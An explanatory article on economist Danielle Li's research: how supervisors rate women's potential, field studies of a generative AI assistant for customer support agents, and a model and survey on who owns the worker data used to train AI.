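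Women may be underrated for potential because people associate leadership with qualities they do not associate with women, and so find it harder to picture a woman in charge. Li and her coauthors mention this explanation in the hiring paper. The ratings could still be accurate if potential means fitness for jobs several levels up, which the next performance score may not reveal. The results for promoted women weaken this argument, though they cannot settle it for the most senior posts. Performance scores are also opinions, so women could seem underrated for potential only because supervisors were too generous about their current work. This is less likely, since it would be odd for the same supervisors to favour women on one scale and not the other.

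The study has taken a long time to reach a journal. In December 2025, the American Economic Association released *Data and Code for: "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025), as it does for articles its journals have accepted. The 30 to 50 percent estimate comes from the 2021 draft, so the final figure may differ.

Even when women outperformed their earlier potential ratings, their later ratings stayed low, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *“Potential” and the gender promotion gap* (2021). The hiring algorithm improves its predictions by updating them whenever new results arrive, but these supervisors kept underrating women even when they had the results. Giving more women a chance may therefore not be enough to correct the ratings.

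## How did she come to study generative AI, and what does she conclude?

Before turning to generative AI, Li spent years studying software that helps people make decisions. "Discretion in Hiring" examined managers who could overrule a test scored by computer. For "Hiring as Exploration", she worked with Lindsey Raymond, then a doctoral student at MIT, on an algorithm that chose whom to interview. She and Raymond later joined Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who studies technology and productivity, to measure the effects of generative AI in an ordinary job.

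Li told Kate O'Sullivan in *AI Expert Spotlight*, an MIT Sloan interview, that she is "less interested in what AI tools are technically capable of" than in how businesses use them. Other researchers had found that programmers and writers worked faster with AI on tasks chosen for an experiment. In real jobs, workers face more unusual problems, and they may ignore the tool or trust it when it is wrong. To study AI at work, the three economists needed a company that already used generative AI every day.

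Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond worked with a firm that sells AI software for customer support and studied its product at one of its clients, a Fortune 500 company that makes business software; they name neither firm. The client introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before the release of ChatGPT. They could therefore report on months of real use in the first draft of *Generative AI at Work*, which they issued in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2025.

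### An assistant for customer support

The client's support agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, solved technical problems by online chat for small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what had gone wrong, and an agent could handle several at once.

Good agents know when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer, but they cannot easily write this down as rules. Economists call such skill tacit knowledge. The AI firm tried to capture it by further training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on past chats labelled with their results. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During a conversation, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agent saw these, and agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions on average.

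Two employees of the AI firm ran all the training sessions, and the client had a limited budget, so agents on the same team got the assistant at different times. This let the economists use difference-in-differences on the records of 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. Before getting the assistant, agents resolved an average of 1.97 issues per hour. Access raised this by 0.30, or 15 percent. (MIT Sloan's *Generative AI and Worker Productivity*, a report on a talk by Li, gives 14 percent, the figure from an earlier draft.) Agents finished each chat faster and handled more chats at once. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

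Managers decided who got the assistant first, and they tended to pick stronger agents. The economists therefore compared agents with their own earlier records, which reduced the estimated gain from 24 percent to 15 percent. They also ran the analysis using only the date when the assistant first reached each team, ignoring which individuals the manager chose. This produced a larger gain of 0.55 issues per hour, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the result.

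The effect varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain, and their customers were slightly less satisfied and slightly less likely to have their problem solved. The strong agents' output did not fall, which suggests that the weak agents' gain was not just recovery from a few bad months. If it were, the strong agents should have slipped back after a few good ones.

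New agents learned the job faster too. Those who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 issues per hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The obvious explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it. There is some support for this in how weaker agents' messages became more like those of stronger agents once they had the assistant, although a change in the problems customers brought could have had the same effect.

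More surprisingly, the assistant helped less with the problems it had the most data on than with somewhat rarer ones. It shortened chats about the most common topics, such as payroll and passwords, by about 10 percent, and chats about moderately rare topics by 14 percent. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, but probably hasn't handled enough of the less common problems to learn from them, whereas the AI had enough examples.

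The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours, which let the economists test whether agents had learned from it or just copied its suggestions. During these failures, agents still finished chats faster than they had before they got the assistant, and the improvement was larger for those who had used it longer. Agents who had often ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. This suggests that agents learned by trying the advice and seeing how customers reacted.

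The evidence from these failures is weaker than the main result. Compared with chats before the assistant was introduced, chats were 10 to 15 percent shorter when it was working and 15 to 25 percent shorter when it was down. It would be odd if agents did better without help, so the chats during the failures may have been easier. The economists also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent had solved the problem.

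The job also seems to have become more pleasant. Customers wrote more politely, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25 percent. Agents with less than six months' experience usually left at a rate of 25 percent, and those with the assistant were about 10 percentage points less likely to leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this difference may overstate the assistant's effect, since managers may have given it to people they expected to stay.

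### Can AI make good workers worse?

The small drop in quality among the best agents is harder to dismiss because Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a larger one at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. In early 2024 Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 support agents an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Because assignment was random, managers' choices of agents could not bias the comparison. Two of the paper's six authors work at Alibaba.

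| | US software company | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chat | About 40 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Who got the assistant | Chosen by managers, at different times | Chosen at random |
| Average result | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Chats 1.1% shorter, ratings up 0.04 points out of 5 |
| Weakest fifth of agents | 36% more issues resolved per hour | Ratings up 0.81 points |
| Strongest fifth of agents | No significant gain, slightly lower quality | Ratings down 0.28 points, more repeat contacts |

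Ni and colleagues think the AI disrupted the best agents' routine. They also considered whether these agents had relied on it too much, but this seems unlikely, because they used it less than anyone else. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they seemed to spend more time in other customers' chats and took longer to reply. The evidence for the extra switching is fairly weak, but the slower replies came in the same later parts of the chat as the apparent switching.

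There is also reason for caution about the exact sizes in the table. An equal average of the five groups' changes in ratings would be well above the overall gain of 0.04 points, so either the groups must have had very unequal weights or some of the estimates are too large. Every agent in the experiment had worked at Alibaba for less than a year, so its "top performers" were talented newcomers, and the experiment provides little evidence about people with long experience. Still, both studies found that weaker agents gained most and that the best did slightly worse work. A company that gives everyone the same assistant and looks only at the average would miss these differences.

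### What happens to the jobs?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total employment at the company. They roughly calculated that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. It would need fewer agents if customers had a fixed number of problems, but if better service led people to ask for help more often, it might need as many as before or more.

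The effect on pay is just as uncertain. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay, and thought the assistant had helped agents earn more bonuses. But companies commonly raise their targets when too many people reach them, so faster agents may end up doing more work for the same money.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in the longer run, companies might hire more beginners because the assistant makes them productive, or might try to build AI that replaces agents altogether. AI may also create some work. One manager told the economists that some contact centres already have their most skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

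Li's findings may not carry over to other kinds of AI. She studied a tool that advises human agents, which makes new agents more useful. A company with a chatbot that can answer customers without an agent may never hire those new agents.

### Who owns what workers know?

The best agents gained least from the assistant, even though it was trained on many of their chats. Over time they followed its suggestions more often, although the quality of their work had slipped a little. If they stop creating their own solutions, the AI will have less to train on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of this during their study, but suggested that companies might need to reward people for contributing to its training.

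Li pursued the problem in *Labor as Capital* (2025), written with Zoë Cullen of Harvard Business School and Shengwu Li, an economist at Harvard. The paper starts from the fact that many employers now record calls, messages and computer screens. An employer used to benefit from an expert's skill only while it kept paying the expert. If it can train an AI on recordings of that person at work, it may keep some of the skill after the person leaves. The three economists use "knowledge supply" to mean the part of a worker's labour that is recorded and could train an AI system.

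In early 2025 they surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80 percent said they knew things their employer had never written down. Each person then watched one of two short videos, chosen at random. Both described AI that could answer customers, file expense reports and make slides, but only one explained that companies can train such tools on recordings of their employees.

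People who saw that explanation were less willing to share what they knew. The economists averaged the answers to five questions, such as whether people would document their work or accept more monitoring, and found that unwillingness rose by 35 percent. Only one of the five answers showed a statistically significant change on its own. The answers were also hypothetical, and someone who says they would refuse to document their work may not refuse when their manager asks.

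A later version of the study, dated March 2026, partly addresses this problem by using real money. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that 971 people could earn a $10 bonus by letting the researchers use their past survey answers. Of those who had learned that such data can train AI, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. These refusals are much better evidence that people care about their data. But survey answers are not the knowledge that makes someone good at a job, and turning down $10 from a researcher is easier than defying an employer.

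The economists also asked people who had seen the explanation which rules they would like. The most popular was individual ownership, which would let each worker decide whether to sell his or her data. Its support was about 70 percent according to the text of the 2025 draft, but 64 percent according to the chart. About 46 percent liked collective ownership by workers, and about as many liked a ban on using the data to develop AI. Most people would not have taken a pay cut to get any of these rules.

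### Why selling your own data may not help

Cullen and colleagues built a mathematical model to compare these rules. In the model, a company and its workers bargain over pay twice. Between rounds, the company can train an AI on whatever the workers revealed in the first.

Suppose a worker produces 20 and bargaining splits the gain from employing that worker equally, so the wage is 10. If the company owns an AI that could produce 10 with the job empty, employing the worker adds only 20 − 10 = 10, and the wage falls to 5. Workers who expect this have a reason to hide what they know in the first round. If hiding is easy, they may reveal so little that output falls and the AI is useless. The company can then be worse off than if it had promised never to train an AI on their work.

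Individual ownership removes workers' reason to hide what they know, because they no longer give their data away by doing their jobs well. But it may give them little bargaining power. If two workers, Ana and Ben, know the same things, either one's data is enough to build the AI worth 10.

| Who refuses to share data | Value of the AI the company can build | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Ana only | 10 | 0 |
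| Ben only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 10 |

If Ana refuses, the company uses Ben's data and loses nothing, so it has no reason to pay her for hers. The same is true of Ben. Each worker's data also gives the company a substitute for the other in wage negotiations, so each can end up with 5 instead of 10 despite owning the data. If they bargain together, they can withhold the whole 10. The company then has no AI to use against either of them, and their wages return to 10. If the AI is good enough to raise total output, they can also claim a share of the increase.

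This is an extreme case, since real colleagues rarely know exactly the same things. The more unique knowledge a worker has, the more the company should be willing to pay for that worker's data. The formal proof that individual ownership can leave every worker worse off assumes equally skilled workers with interchangeable data. It also requires at least three workers, because with only two the company might pay extra in the first round to get a second source of data.

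The argument for collective ownership leaves out the hardest part of running a union, which is dividing the pay among its members. In the model, the union maximises its members' total pay. A real union would have to decide how much more to give a star whose records are worth far more than a beginner's, and the star might prefer to sell alone. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. The model also has only one company, and workers who leave it earn nothing, so an expert whom rival employers want would be in a stronger position than Ana.

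In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild won contract terms that stop studios from using film recordings to train AI versions of actors without consent. Most American workers have no such protection, because US law generally lets employers decide what happens to data from work. The model gives good reason to think that workers would get more by bargaining over this data together, but it cannot determine how they should divide the proceeds.

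### Her public views

In her interview for a series that MIT Sloan's *Ideas Made to Matter* ran in October 2024, Li named shared learning as the greatest opportunity in AI. In the past, someone could find a good way to help an upset customer and nobody else would hear about it. With AI trained on such attempts, she said, one person's work can help someone in another job or another country. Her main warning was about managers who adopt AI for fear of being left behind. That fear, she told O'Sullivan, may lead a company to back a poor plan simply because it involves AI.

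Her later comments put more emphasis on how shared learning may harm the people others learn from. In 2025 she told the New York Times that AI could hurt experienced workers, because their pay depends on their skills being rare and AI lets those skills exist outside the workers themselves. In her research with Cullen and Shengwu Li, she argues that workers need a say in how companies use their data and a share of the income from it.

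Li also sits on the AI Advisory Council of Workday, which sells companies software for managing their staff. Workday has a commercial interest in how employers use AI and workers' records, although it would not obviously benefit from workers having stronger rights over their data.
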